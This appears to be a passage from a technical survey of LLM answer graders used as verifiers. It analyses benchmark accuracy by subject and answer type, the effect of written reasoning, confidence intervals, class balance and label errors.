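Results from the two science test sets seem to conflict on physics. In SCI-VerifyBench, physics was the hardest subject for all 18 graders. GPT-5 scored 74.6% in physics and 82.6% in mathematics, but at least 88% in chemistry, biology and general questions. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower scores in mathematics and physics to the complex transformations those subjects involve, whereas the others mostly require the right background knowledge.

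On Li and colleagues' VerifyBench, every grader that could write at length got its highest or second-highest score in physics. Qwen3-14B scored 97.0% in physics and 85.4% in mathematics.

Part of the explanation is that QwQ-32B answered most of the physics questions correctly. The published recall figures are consistent with 876 correct responses out of 997, so a grader that accepted every physics response would have been about 88% accurate. In mathematics, only about 36% of the responses were correct.

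Separating the two kinds of error gives a fairer comparison. The same figures show that Qwen3-14B accepted about 14% of incorrect responses in physics and 12% in mathematics. It rejected 1.5% of correct responses in physics but 20% in mathematics. It was therefore much better at recognising correct answers in physics than in mathematics, but no better at catching incorrect ones.

Other graders also had trouble recognising correct mathematics. xVerify-8B-I rejected 44% of the correct mathematical responses but fewer than 10% in each of the other subjects. A policy trained on its verdicts would receive no reward for nearly half of its correct responses in mathematics.

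The results for biology are less certain. Li and colleagues describe about 1,000 questions per subject, but their overall scores are consistent with the per-subject scores only if biology contributed 249. The three Qwen2.5 models scored between 55% and 62% on the biology questions, far below their scores in the other subjects.

Extra training and size didn't always help in chemistry. SCI-Verifier-8B scored 80.6% on the chemistry part of SCI-VerifyBench, below GPT-5 (88.0%), GPT-OSS-120B (84.2%), and the smaller SCI-Verifier-4B (83.2%).

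### Accuracy by answer type

VerifyBench has 500 responses for each of its four answer types, half of them correct.

| Grader | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 85.6% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| xVerify-8B | 93.8% | 89.6% | 95.2% | 89.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 94.2% | 89.8% | 96.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% |
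| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 91.4% |

Math-Verify's accuracy on multiple choice and text is close to the 50% it would get by rejecting everything. If it accepted no wrong answers, its accuracies correspond to a recall of 71% for numbers, 51% for expressions, 10% for multiple choice and 3% for text. Its default settings look for LaTeX and plain expressions, so it probably missed many option letters and nearly all phrases. Language models can easily read both, so the gap between rules and models is 12 points or less for numbers but around 40 for multiple choice and text.

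The models were less accurate on expressions and text than on numbers and multiple choice. Yan and colleagues also split each type into subtypes. Within expressions, GPT-4o scored 98.0% on sets and 94.5% on both intervals and matrices, but 84.6% on formulas and 78.1% on equations. Qwen3-32B, the strongest of the four models in this analysis, dropped to 87.5% on equations. There were only 64 equations, so a single response changes the score by about 1.6 percentage points.

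Equations can be hard to grade because a correct one may look very different from the reference. When a response leaves an expression unsimplified, the models often reject it without working out whether it equals the reference. In the particle question, a model making this mistake would reject 3y = 2x − 20 because the reference begins with y.

The models made a different mistake on lists of numbers, often rejecting a response that gave the right values in another order, even though the order usually doesn't matter. GPT-4o scored 87.1% on lists, compared with 94.8% on numbers overall. On text, it scored 93.3% when the answer was a specific word or phrase, and 85.3% when it had to judge whether two descriptions meant the same thing.

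On VerifyBench-Hard, 430 of the 1,000 responses are multiple choice, which helps explain why the trained graders rank so high there. CompassVerifier-32B graded 95.6% of these correctly and Qwen3-32B only 68.1%, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of CompassVerifier's 16-point lead. On expressions, the number of responses they graded correctly differed by one. On Principia VerifyBench, which has no multiple-choice answers, the CompassVerifier models were less accurate than the general-purpose ones.

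Rule-based grading still did well on numerical answers. Math-Verify scored 84.5% on the 252 numerical responses in VerifyBench-Hard, the highest of any grader, though it judged only one more response correctly than GPT-OSS-120B.

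## Whether the written reasoning causes the gain

When the Kimi and Seed teams tested their own graders, each team's reasoning grader made far fewer mistakes than its direct one. But each team also trained its two graders differently, so something other than the written reasoning could explain the difference.

Kimi's two graders were trained on the same number of examples, but the reasoning grader's examples also included a written comparison. From each one, it could learn how to show that 3y = 2x − 20 matches the reference, as well as that it does. One set may also have had better labels than the other. We can't tell from the published figures how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much came from better examples.

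The Seed-Thinking-Verifier had extra training in mathematical reasoning, and the test put its rival, the Seed-Verifier, at a disadvantage. The team had picked examples that the Seed-Verifier couldn't handle consistently. Almost any other competent grader would beat it on such a set, because that grader would make its mistakes on different examples.

Li and colleagues found that graders are also highly sensitive to the structure of their input, such as whether they receive an extracted answer or a whole response. A fair test of reasoning therefore has to keep the model, its training, the marking instructions and the responses the same.

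### The same model with and without reasoning

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade two sets of responses with and without reasoning before the verdict. On 6,122 test responses, reasoning raised its accuracy from 96.39% to 96.95%, or about 34 more correct verdicts. On 6,468 responses to questions from other datasets, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 96.18% to 95.92%, or about 17 fewer. Accuracy on mathematics changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in both sets. GPT-4o had also labelled all these responses before human annotators checked them. If the annotators saw its labels and kept some of its mistakes, these scores are a little too high.

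Zheng and colleagues found the opposite. They ran models of several sizes on VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard, using one prompt for a step-by-step analysis followed by a verdict and another for the verdict alone. The two prompts contain almost the same marking rules. Every model they show was more accurate when it wrote the analysis first, and they describe the gains as substantial. The verdict-only prompt still includes instructions to check algebra step by step and try several numerical values, although the grader has no room to write out this work.

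Comparing two papers gives a rough estimate of the gain. Liu and colleagues tested graders on VerifierBench, prompting them to reply with only a letter. They report accuracy by subject area. Averaging these figures, weighted by the number of examples in each area, gives an overall score to compare with the one from Zheng and colleagues.

| Grader | Liu and colleagues, direct | Zheng and colleagues | Mode in the second test |
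|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 78.7% | 78.0% | Direct |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.9% | 89.9% | Direct |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.4% | 82.6% | Reasoning |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 85.6% | Reasoning |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 71.8% | 88.4% | Reasoning |

The scores of the two graders that gave direct verdicts in both papers barely changed, while the other three graders gained 17 to 27 points. Qwen2.5-72B gives the clearest evidence, because the Qwen3 models reason by default and may have done some reasoning in the first test too.

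Some of this gain may come from the prompt's instructions rather than the reasoning. On VerifyBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.5% with the direct prompt from Liu and colleagues and 85.2% with the reasoning prompt from Zheng and colleagues, a gain of about 7 points. When Liu and colleagues replaced their own prompt with the one published with VerifyBench, the same model's score fell to about 63%, a drop about twice as large as the apparent gain from reasoning.

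The way these test sets were built explains much of the conflict with the GPT-4o result. When building VerifierBench, the CompassVerifier team first removed every response on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed when grading without reasoning. At least one direct verdict was therefore wrong on each remaining response, and the three models later scored only 56% to 62% on the finished set, which left a lot of room for improvement. On the responses that GPT-4o graded, direct verdicts were already about 96% accurate, so reasoning could add at most 4 points. A 20-point gain on VerifierBench therefore doesn't mean that reasoning would produce a similar gain on ordinary responses.

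Zheng and colleagues also trained graders on the same data with and without reasoning. Grading without reasoning took less computation but was much less accurate. This is better evidence than the Kimi and Seed pairs, because both versions had the same questions, responses and labels. But the reasoning version also learned from comparisons written by much larger models. The team could have made the grader trained on those comparisons answer with only a letter, to separate the benefit of that training from the benefit of reasoning while grading.

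### When CompassVerifier reasoned

CompassVerifier wrote some reasoning on SCI-VerifyBench but gave direct verdicts on VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard. Zheng and colleagues write that they used its default prompt throughout, but the outputs fit two modes that Liu and colleagues describe on their project page. The normal mode outputs a single letter, and the other gives a detailed analysis of complex problems.

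SCI-Verifier-8B led CompassVerifier-32B by 8.3 points on SCI-VerifyBench, where both graders reasoned. On the two benchmarks where CompassVerifier gave direct verdicts, the lead was only 3.1 points (VerifierBench) and 2.0 points (VerifyBench-Hard). If reasoning were the main reason for SCI-Verifier's lead, the lead should have been larger on those two benchmarks.

Two other differences probably matter more on SCI-VerifyBench. SCI-Verifier's training examples came from the same pool as the test. CompassVerifier-32B was one of the five models that judged the candidate examples. The team then favored examples on which human experts had overruled the models, which lowers the scores of all five.

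### Short and long reasoning

A grader that benefits from some reasoning won't necessarily benefit from more. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, comes in an "instruct" version and a "thinking" version that reasons at length before answering. Zheng and colleagues let both versions write out their reasoning, so they compared shorter reasoning with longer reasoning.

| Test set | Instruct: accuracy | Instruct: tokens | Thinking: accuracy | Thinking: tokens |
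|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-VerifyBench | 78.16% | 685 | 76.96% | 1,715 |
| VerifierBench | 88.78% | 972 | 90.42% | 2,439 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 88.70% | 810 | 88.60% | 2,226 |

The thinking version wrote at least two and a half times as much as the instruct version. It graded 30 fewer responses correctly on SCI-VerifyBench, 46 more on VerifierBench and one fewer on VerifyBench-Hard. The instruct version did better on SCI-VerifyBench even though it was on that benchmark's panel of five models, which made the selection work against it.

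The thinking version graded 16 more responses correctly in chemistry and four more each in mathematics and physics, but 37 fewer in biology and 17 fewer in general questions. Only the loss in biology is large for a set of 500 responses.

Other models can also grade well while writing little. On SCI-VerifyBench, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate than Qwen3-235B-A22B while writing about a fortieth as many tokens. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra length made Qwen3 less accurate.

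SCI-Verifier was wordier but no more accurate when trained on complete reasoning traces than when trained on short summaries. Zheng and colleagues conclude that grading is a fairly simple task that doesn't need long chains of reasoning. But this evidence is weaker if the limit of 1,024 tokens per training example applied in this experiment too, because it would have cut off many of the complete traces.

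Long reasoning can clearly harm grading by small models. Huang and colleagues compared two untrained graders, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on answers to four mathematics datasets. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which writes short reasoning, accepted 88% to 96% of correct answers. A DeepSeek model that reasons at length accepted only 72% to 78%. Precision was about 95% or higher for both, so the long reasoning mostly led the DeepSeek model to reject correct answers.

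Many of those answers were easy enough for a simple program to match. When Math-Verify ran first and the DeepSeek model checked only the answers that Math-Verify rejected, the combined recall rose to between 90% and 98%, about the same as for Qwen2.5-1.5B with Math-Verify. Huang and colleagues call the DeepSeek model's rejection of such easy answers overthinking. Random sampling may have contributed to these rejections, since they sampled the DeepSeek models' output but always took the most probable token from the Qwen models. With 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of model had nearly equal recall.

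### Graders on the answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues also scored model graders on only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, which are the ones a model grader receives when a rule-based check runs first. Roughly one in six of these answers was correct, judging by the precision of random guessing. The table gives averages over the four mathematics datasets.

| Grader | Trained to grade | Reasoning | Precision | Recall |
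|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | Short | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | Long | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | Long | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | Long | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| xVerify-0.5B | Yes | None | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| xVerify-3B | Yes | None | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 0.86 |

xVerify-3B, a direct grader, beat the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on both measures with fewer than half the parameters. It would be easy to conclude that training matters more than reasoning, but the trained graders had another advantage. To discourage overthinking, the team gave untrained models only the reference answer and the model's answer, while the trained graders also received the question. An untrained grader therefore had to compare C_n^4 with n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 without knowing that the question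 was about counting intersections.

The same problem affects R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which the team made by training the smaller DeepSeek model on about 20,000 of its own gradings, all with verdicts that matched GPT-4o's. Recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62, but the new grader was also given the question. It still did no better than xVerify-0.5B, which has a third as many parameters and writes no reasoning.

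General-Verifier and xVerify-3B make a better pair, since both were trained graders and both received the question. General-Verifier reasons and has half as many parameters. Precision was equal, but General-Verifier recognised more of the correct answers:

| Recall | Math | ORZ-Math | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-3B (direct) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| General-Verifier (reasoning) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

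Nearly all of its advantage came from the two datasets on which the direct grader missed the most correct answers. This would be expected if reasoning helps with answers that take some work to compare. But General-Verifier also started from a model specialised in mathematics and learned from Gemini's output, while xVerify's labels came from GPT-4o and human annotators. The samples are also small. Math-Verify rejected about 5% of correct answers on Math, so the recall figures for that dataset are based on fewer than 100 answers.

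### Whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

Even where reasoning raises accuracy, the reasons a grader writes may not determine its verdict. The model could reach a verdict while reading the response and then write a comparison to fit. The text might still help by giving the model more computation before it outputs a letter.

Training does little to prevent a grader from reaching the right verdict after faulty reasoning. In the reinforcement learning stage for SCI-Verifier, the reward depends on the verdict and the length of the output. A grader that writes a faulty comparison and then the right verdict gets the same reward as one that writes an equally long, sound comparison.

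In an example from Huang and colleagues, a DeepSeek grader compares the answer 45° with the reference π/4. In its private reasoning, it multiplies 45 by π/180, gets π/4 and concludes that the answers match. It then writes a separate explanation that converts the other way, from π/4 to 45°. The private calculation may well have produced the verdict, but the explanation probably didn't, because the model had already reached its conclusion.

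Some indirect evidence suggests that written reasoning affects verdicts. Huang and colleagues found that misleading text in an answer fooled General-Verifier more often than it fooled the xVerify models, which give verdicts directly. They suggest that such text steers the grader's reasoning toward the wrong verdict, but they didn't test this. Another explanation they offer is that training on plain correct-or-incorrect verdicts may teach a grader to ignore irrelevant text.

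A researcher could test this more directly by editing the reasoning partway through. In the particle example, they could change the grader's line "3y = 2x − 20" to "3y = 2x + 20" and let the grader continue. If it still accepted the response without correcting the line, that line probably didn't determine the verdict. Replacing the whole comparison with unrelated text of the same length would show whether extra computation alone is enough to produce the gain. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report such an experiment, so their results show that writing something first can help, but not why.

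This matters less for checking a single verdict than for predicting what the grader will do next. Anyone can confirm that multiplying y = 2x/3 − 20/3 by 3 gives 3y = 2x − 20, however the grader reached its decision. But a sound comparison on one response does not guarantee that the grader relies on the same method for others.

### Which answers benefit

The direct scores on VerifierBench show where a grader without reasoning still has room to improve. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies by answer type:

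| Answer type | Examples | xVerify-8B | CompassVerifier-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 891 | 92.6% | 96.2% |
| True or false | 46 | 71.7% | 95.7% |
| Several parts | 281 | 73.0% | 93.6% |
| Sequence | 468 | 88.3% | 93.2% |
| Short text | 354 | 65.3% | 88.4% |
| Number | 434 | 65.2% | 80.9% |
| Formula | 343 | 66.6% | 79.9% |

A well-trained direct grader can recognise an option letter or match a list of words with few mistakes. It has much more trouble with numbers and formulas, which often require a calculation before the two answers can be compared. Reasoning can help most with these, and the datasets on which General-Verifier did better than xVerify-3B support this. But many mathematical answers are easy to compare, and reasoning adds almost nothing when grading them, as the GPT-4o result illustrates.

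Reasoning is therefore most likely to be worth the extra compute for equations in different forms, expressions that need several steps of algebra, quantities in different units, and notation whose meaning depends on the question. A few hundred tokens are usually enough. Rules or a trained direct grader will usually do as well on option letters and answers that already match the reference, and a small model that reasons at length may do worse on them.

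## What an accuracy figure can and cannot establish

Reasoning helps much more with some responses than with others, so a reasoning grader's lead over a direct one depends on which responses are in the test. The score also depends on the number of responses, the share that are correct, the grader's prompt, and the reliability of the labels.

### Tests built from difficult responses

ByteDance's Seed team tested its two graders on 456 examples, chosen because the direct grader was unstable on them. It scored 82.7% and the reasoning grader 99.3%. Let w be the share of such examples among the responses a grader normally receives. Its overall accuracy is then

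w × (accuracy on unstable examples) + (1 − w) × (accuracy on the rest).

Suppose w is 5% and both graders are right 99% of the time on the rest. The direct grader's overall accuracy is then about 98.2% and the reasoning grader's about 99.0%, so the gap shrinks from 16.6 points to 0.83. This is still a useful gain, because the reasoning grader would make about 10 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts and the direct grader about 18. But the gain depends on both graders being equally accurate on ordinary responses. If overthinking lowered the reasoning grader's accuracy on those to 98%, the direct grader would be slightly more accurate overall.

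*Seed1.5-Thinking* reports accuracies of over 98% and over 99% on training examples, so the gap between them could be about one point. But both figures are lower bounds, and accuracy on training examples can overstate accuracy on new ones.

Principia VerifyBench, the test set in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, contains only answers on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed. This is an efficient way to find out which of the two is more accurate, because when they agree, they are both right or both wrong, and those answers add nothing to the difference between their scores. But the disagreements alone can't show how accurate either grader is overall.

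For example, suppose the two graders disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and o3 is right on 940 of these, about the rate the annotators found. Its lead over Math-Verify is then 8.8 points, however many of the other 9,000 answers both graders get wrong. But o3's accuracy is 98.5% if both are wrong on 90 of those answers, and 90.4% if both are wrong on 900. Both graders might reject a correct piecewise function because proving the equivalence takes a page of algebra, and no annotator would see that answer.

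The Principia team sampled equal numbers of disagreements in each direction, regardless of how common each kind was. This hardly affects the result here, because o3 was right on about 95% of the answers that only Math-Verify had accepted and 93% of those that only o3 had accepted.

For SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues sent human experts only the responses on which five models disagreed. At least one of the five verdicts on each response must be wrong, so the models' average accuracy can't exceed 80% if they repeat their verdicts in the final test. In the published results, they averaged 76.0%. This figure is low largely because of how the team chose the responses, so it is a poor guide to how the same models would grade ordinary scientific answers.

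The team also required the experts to agree on every label, which removed responses that people find ambiguous. The remaining responses are hard for models but fairly clear to experts. Scores on this set therefore provide little information about accuracy on easy responses or ones that depend on debatable marking conventions.

Even the easier VerifyBench is selective. Yan and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect response to each question, which excludes questions that the models all got right or all got wrong.

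Authors also choose which score to emphasise. The abstract of the other VerifyBench, by Li and colleagues, reports a specialised grader's best accuracy, 96.48% in chemistry. In the paper's main comparison, the two xVerify models scored only 90% to 91% across all four subjects. The highest of many scores is usually helped by chance or by an unusually favourable subject.

### How much could be chance

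If the Seed team had drawn another 456 examples in the same way, both graders would probably have scored slightly differently. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the accuracy they would have on a very large set of such examples. The Wilson interval works well for scores near 100%. If a grader is right on a share p of n responses, the interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

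where z is 1.96. The simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give Seed's reasoning grader a range of 98.6% to 100.1%, which includes impossible values.

| Grader | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | 453 of 456 | 99.3% | 98.1–99.8% |
| Seed-Verifier | 377 of 456 | 82.7% | 78.9–85.9% |
| o3 on Principia VerifyBench | 158 of 168 | 94.05% | 89.4–96.7% |
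| Qwen3-32B on VerifyBench's equations | 56 of 64 | 87.5% | 77.2–93.5% |

The two Seed intervals are far apart, so chance can't explain the gap on these examples. o3's interval is wide enough to include the scores of five other graders on the same test. Qwen3-32B's interval is even wider, so it is hard to draw conclusions about single answer types.

The reasoning grader in *Kimi k1.5* scored about 98.5%, but no one can calculate a confidence interval without knowing how many verdicts the team checked. If 197 out of 200 were correct, the 95% confidence interval would be 95.7% to 99.5%, and if 1,970 out of 2,000 were correct, it would be 97.9% to 98.9%.

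These intervals cover only the chance in drawing responses, not biased selection or wrong labels. They also assume that the responses are independent. Zheng and colleagues generated several rewritten answers per question, so the 150 responses in each subject could come from far fewer than 150 questions. A grader that misinterprets a question may misjudge every rewritten answer to it, and the true uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

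When two graders mark the same responses, comparing their separate intervals can hide a real difference. *AutoVerifier* compares its language model alone with the same model plus code modules on the 2,000 VerifyBench responses. The model alone scored 96.20% (interval 95.27–96.95%) and the combination scored 96.75% (95.88–97.44%). These intervals overlap for about two-thirds of their width, but the modules corrected 11 of the model's mistakes and introduced none, and the interval for the difference, 0.23 to 0.87 points, excludes zero. Most responses are equally easy or hard for both versions, and comparing the versions response by response removes this shared variation.

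*AutoVerifier* has much weaker evidence for what it calls "a large margin" over other teams' graders. The best of those graders scored 96.60% on VerifyBench, so the lead there is 0.15 points, or three responses. On VerifierBench, the lead is also about three responses, out of 2,817. Without the other graders' individual verdicts, nobody can calculate a paired interval for these differences.

Measuring an accuracy of about 95% to within one point either way takes around 1,800 independent responses. Measuring it to within half a point takes four times as many.

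### The share of correct responses

A weak policy might answer only 5% of hard questions correctly. Suppose its grader has 98% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Out of 1,000 responses, the grader accepts 49 of the 50 correct ones and 19 of the 950 incorrect ones. Only 49 of the 68 accepted responses, or 72%, are correct.

In general, if c is the share of responses that are correct, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate, then

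precision = cR / (cR + (1 − c)F).

The table applies the same two error rates to models of different strength. The grader's accuracy is 98% in every row.

| Responses that are correct | Responses accepted | Correct among the accepted | Correct among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8% | 72.1% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 26.0% | 94.2% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 7.5% |

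The second column is the score each model would receive on a benchmark. The weakest model's score is over a third too high, while the strongest model's is slightly too low. Someone who knows both error rates can recover the true accuracy using c = (share accepted − F) / (R − F). For the weakest model, this gives (0.068 − 0.02) / 0.96, or 5%. But if the false positive rate were actually 3%, the same 6.8% would mean that only 4% of the responses were correct. When a model is weak, a small error in F therefore has a large effect on the estimated accuracy.

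A grader's accuracy can also change with the share of correct responses in the test set. In *AutoVerifier*, exact string matching scores 50.55% on VerifyBench and 70.76% on VerifyBench-Hard. A program that rejected every response would score about the same, 50.0% and 70.9%, because those are the shares of incorrect responses in the two sets.

Exact matching behaves almost like a program that rejects every response, probably because a long response is hardly ever identical to a short reference. On VerifyBench, it judged 1,011 responses correctly (50.55%), only 11 more than it would have by rejecting them all. The class balance therefore explains its higher score on VerifyBench-Hard. The remaining difference of 0.14 points may come from the data, because *AutoVerifier* used 978 of the 1,000 responses in that set.

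According to Yan and colleagues, VerifyBench-Hard contains so many incorrect responses because larger models tend to accept wrong answers. The disagreements used to build the set therefore occur mostly on incorrect responses.

One remedy is to report balanced accuracy, the average of R and 1 − F. A grader that rejects everything then scores 50%, whatever the share of correct responses. But balanced accuracy still gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, so readers also need R and F separately.

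### Conflicting scores for the same grader

CompassVerifier-32B has at least five published scores on SCI-VerifyBench.

| Source | Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Default prompt, some reasoning | 78.00% |
| Zheng and colleagues | xVerify's prompt, modified to allow reasoning | 81.00% |
| Feng and colleagues | Verdict only | 85.3% |
| Feng and colleagues | Reasoning | 85.5% |
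| *AutoVerifier* | Listed as a baseline | 86.24% |

Changing the prompt accounts for a three-point difference in Zheng and colleagues' own tests. Written reasoning explains almost nothing, since Feng and colleagues' two scores differ by only 0.2 points. Random variation between runs is also an unlikely cause, because Feng and colleagues averaged three runs on 2,500 responses.

Other graders' scores provide a clue, since both papers report results for the same eight graders on SCI-VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard. For the CompassVerifier models, the table's scores match those from runs with reasoning on SCI-VerifyBench and without reasoning on VerifyBench-Hard.

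| Grader | SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues | SCI-VerifyBench, Feng and colleagues | Hard, Zheng and colleagues | Hard, Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.3% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5% | 83.9% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 76.3% | 84.2% | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% | 80.3% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 78.0% | 85.5% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
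| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.6% | 84.8% | 85.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.2% | 85.9% | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| xVerify-8B | 75.2% | 78.1% | 83.2% | 83.3% |

All eight graders scored higher on SCI-VerifyBench in Feng and colleagues' tests, by about 7.5 points on average, but six of them scored lower on VerifyBench-Hard. Whatever raised the scores was therefore specific to SCI-VerifyBench, rather than a general advantage of the test set-up.

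A prompt can help on one test and hurt on another. When Zheng and colleagues switched to xVerify's prompt, GPT-OSS-20B gained 8 points on SCI-VerifyBench and lost 6 on VerifyBench-Hard. On SCI-VerifyBench, the same switch raised the scores of four graders and lowered those of four others, and the average changed by less than one point. A prompt alone therefore seems unlikely to produce an average gain of 7.5 points with no losses.

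Judging from the pattern of scores, the most likely explanation is that the two teams used different releases of SCI-VerifyBench, with some responses or labels changed in between. The teams may also have extracted verdicts from the graders' output differently.

The 86.24% in *AutoVerifier* is harder to trace because it matches none of the four earlier scores. The paper's scores for CompassVerifier-32B on VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard, by contrast, are the ones Yan and colleagues published, and its SCI-VerifyBench scores for SCI-Verifier and CoSineVerifier match those in the papers that introduced those verifiers. The 86.24% is closest to Feng and colleagues' results, so it may come from the same release of the test.

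These differences can change the conclusion. In Zheng and colleagues' results, SCI-Verifier-8B grades 207 more of the 2,500 responses correctly than CompassVerifier-32B does. *AutoVerifier* compares SCI-Verifier's original score of 86.28% with CompassVerifier's newer score of 86.24%, which reduces the lead to one response. If the two scores come from different releases, that comparison doesn't show which grader is better.

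### Mistakes in the labels

If a share e of the labels is wrong and a grader's own mistakes are unrelated to them, a grader with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 3% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect grader would score 97%, and a grader that is right 98% of the time would score about 95.1%. A grader that scored 99% on this test would have to share some of the annotators' mistakes.

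Disagreement between annotators gives some idea of how uncertain the labels are. The published figures for the Principia test imply that, of the 32 answers dropped because annotators did not agree, only o3 had accepted 25 and only Math-Verify had accepted 7, so people found o3's acceptances harder to confirm or reject. The published 94% accuracy for o3 excludes these 32 answers. Over all 200 answers, its accuracy would be 79% if it were wrong on all 32 and 95% if it were right on all of them.

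#### Conventions inside an accuracy score

Annotators may agree because they follow the same marking convention, and a grader can raise its accuracy by learning that convention. *AutoVerifier* calls such conventions "inductive biases" and is designed to learn them from labelled mistakes. The team measured the value of each group of code modules by removing it and letting the language model grade the responses that group had handled.

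Removing the modules for invalid or conflicting outputs lowered average accuracy the most, by 0.43 points, while removing those for symbolic mathematics and intervals lowered it by 0.21. Much of the system's gain therefore came from skills other than recognising equivalent formulas. Total accuracy alone doesn't show how much of an improvement comes from mathematics and how much from knowing how the annotators treat a response with two conflicting answers.

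Test designers can also avoid choosing a convention by leaving out the responses that depend on it. According to *AutoVerifier*, the CompassVerifier team treated ambiguous numerical tolerances as outside the scope of correct-or-incorrect grading. A laboratory that grades physics answers still has to decide how many digits to require, and a score that excludes these cases won't help predict how the grader will handle them.

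#### Reviewing only the disagreements

*AutoVerifier* attributes 53 of the 80 disagreements it reviewed to faulty labels or ambiguity. The reported accuracies imply about 585 disagreements across the four benchmarks. If the 80 were typical, around 390 responses, or 4.7% of all those tested, had a faulty label or no clear answer. That share is larger than most of the gaps between leading graders. The estimate could easily be too high, because the reviewers were judging their own system and may not have chosen the 80 at random.

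Reviewing only the labels that a grader disputed can raise its score but cannot lower it. When reviewers correct one of these labels, a recorded mistake becomes a correct verdict. They never check the wrong labels that the grader matched, and correcting those would lower its score.

The code modules in *AutoVerifier* agreed with the labels on all 2,665 responses they graded. If 0.5% of those labels were wrong, a perfect grader would have disagreed with about 13 of them. Either the modules graded unusually clear cases, or they reproduced the labels' mistakes. Both are possible because each module abstains unless a response fits a narrow rule that the team had checked against labelled examples.

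#### Wrong reference answers

Annotators who label whether a response matches the reference answer usually assume the reference is correct. If the reference is wrong, even an accurate match label can be misleading about whether the response is scientifically correct.

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, including 45 of those 50. A grader that compares answers perfectly will reject those 45 correct responses, so the model will score at most 86%, even though the grader's measured accuracy is 100%. A better model would lose even more points, because it would give more correct answers that don't match the faulty references. A grader that detected a faulty reference and accepted the correct response would have a lower measured accuracy.

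Among more than 63,000 responses on which their labelling models disagreed, Feng and colleagues attributed 6.0% to a defective question or reference answer. Language models made these attributions, and the figure covers only disputed responses, so it isn't an estimate of how many references are wrong.

Zhai and colleagues reviewed Humanity's Last Exam and passed only about a quarter of the items unchanged. This is stronger evidence that such faults can be common, at least on very hard questions. SCI-VerifyBench takes its mathematics questions from Omni-MATH, another difficult benchmark, so any wrong references in Omni-MATH could also have carried over into the grading test.

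The Seed team had experts check a reference if strong models agreed on a different answer, or if the models contradicted it after very little reasoning. This can't catch a wrong reference when the models give the same wrong answer. It will also miss many errors on questions so hard that the models give a different answer each time, and those are the questions where the reference's writer is most likely to have made a mistake.

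### A more convincing comparison

To test whether reasoning improves grading, a team could run one model with and without written reasoning on a random sample of the responses the team needs to grade. People would label the responses without seeing the model's verdicts. They would also need separate labels for answers that depend on an unstated convention and for wrong references. The team could then report scores with and without these cases.

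When both versions are usually right, the team can estimate their overall accuracy with less work by labelling every response on which they disagree and a random sample of the rest. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 10,000 responses, and the team labels those 300 plus 700 drawn at random from the other 9,700. If the reasoning version is right on 240 of the disagreements and the direct version on the other 60, reasoning adds 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. If both versions are wrong on 7 of the 700, they probably share about 97 mistakes among the 9,700. The reasoning version is then about 98.4% accurate and the direct version about 96.6%. Principia VerifyBench has labels for the disagreements but not for a random sample of the agreements.

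The report should give the number of correct and incorrect responses, both error rates with intervals, and the number of responses that only one version graded correctly. Separate results by subject and answer type would show whether the gain comes from equations or from option letters. If the grader is used as a reward model, its false positive rate should be measured on an especially large sample of incorrect responses. Even if a grader accepts none of 300 incorrect responses, the 95% Wilson interval for its false positive rate extends to 1.3%. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes about 765 incorrect responses with no false positives.

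Other teams need the individual verdicts and labels to make paired comparisons with their own graders. They also need the exact prompt, the model version, the sampling settings, the output limit, the release of the test set, and the rule for counting a missing verdict. With these details, someone could rerun CompassVerifier-32B on SCI-VerifyBench and find out why its score ranges from 78% to 86%.

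## Reasoning graders as the reward in training

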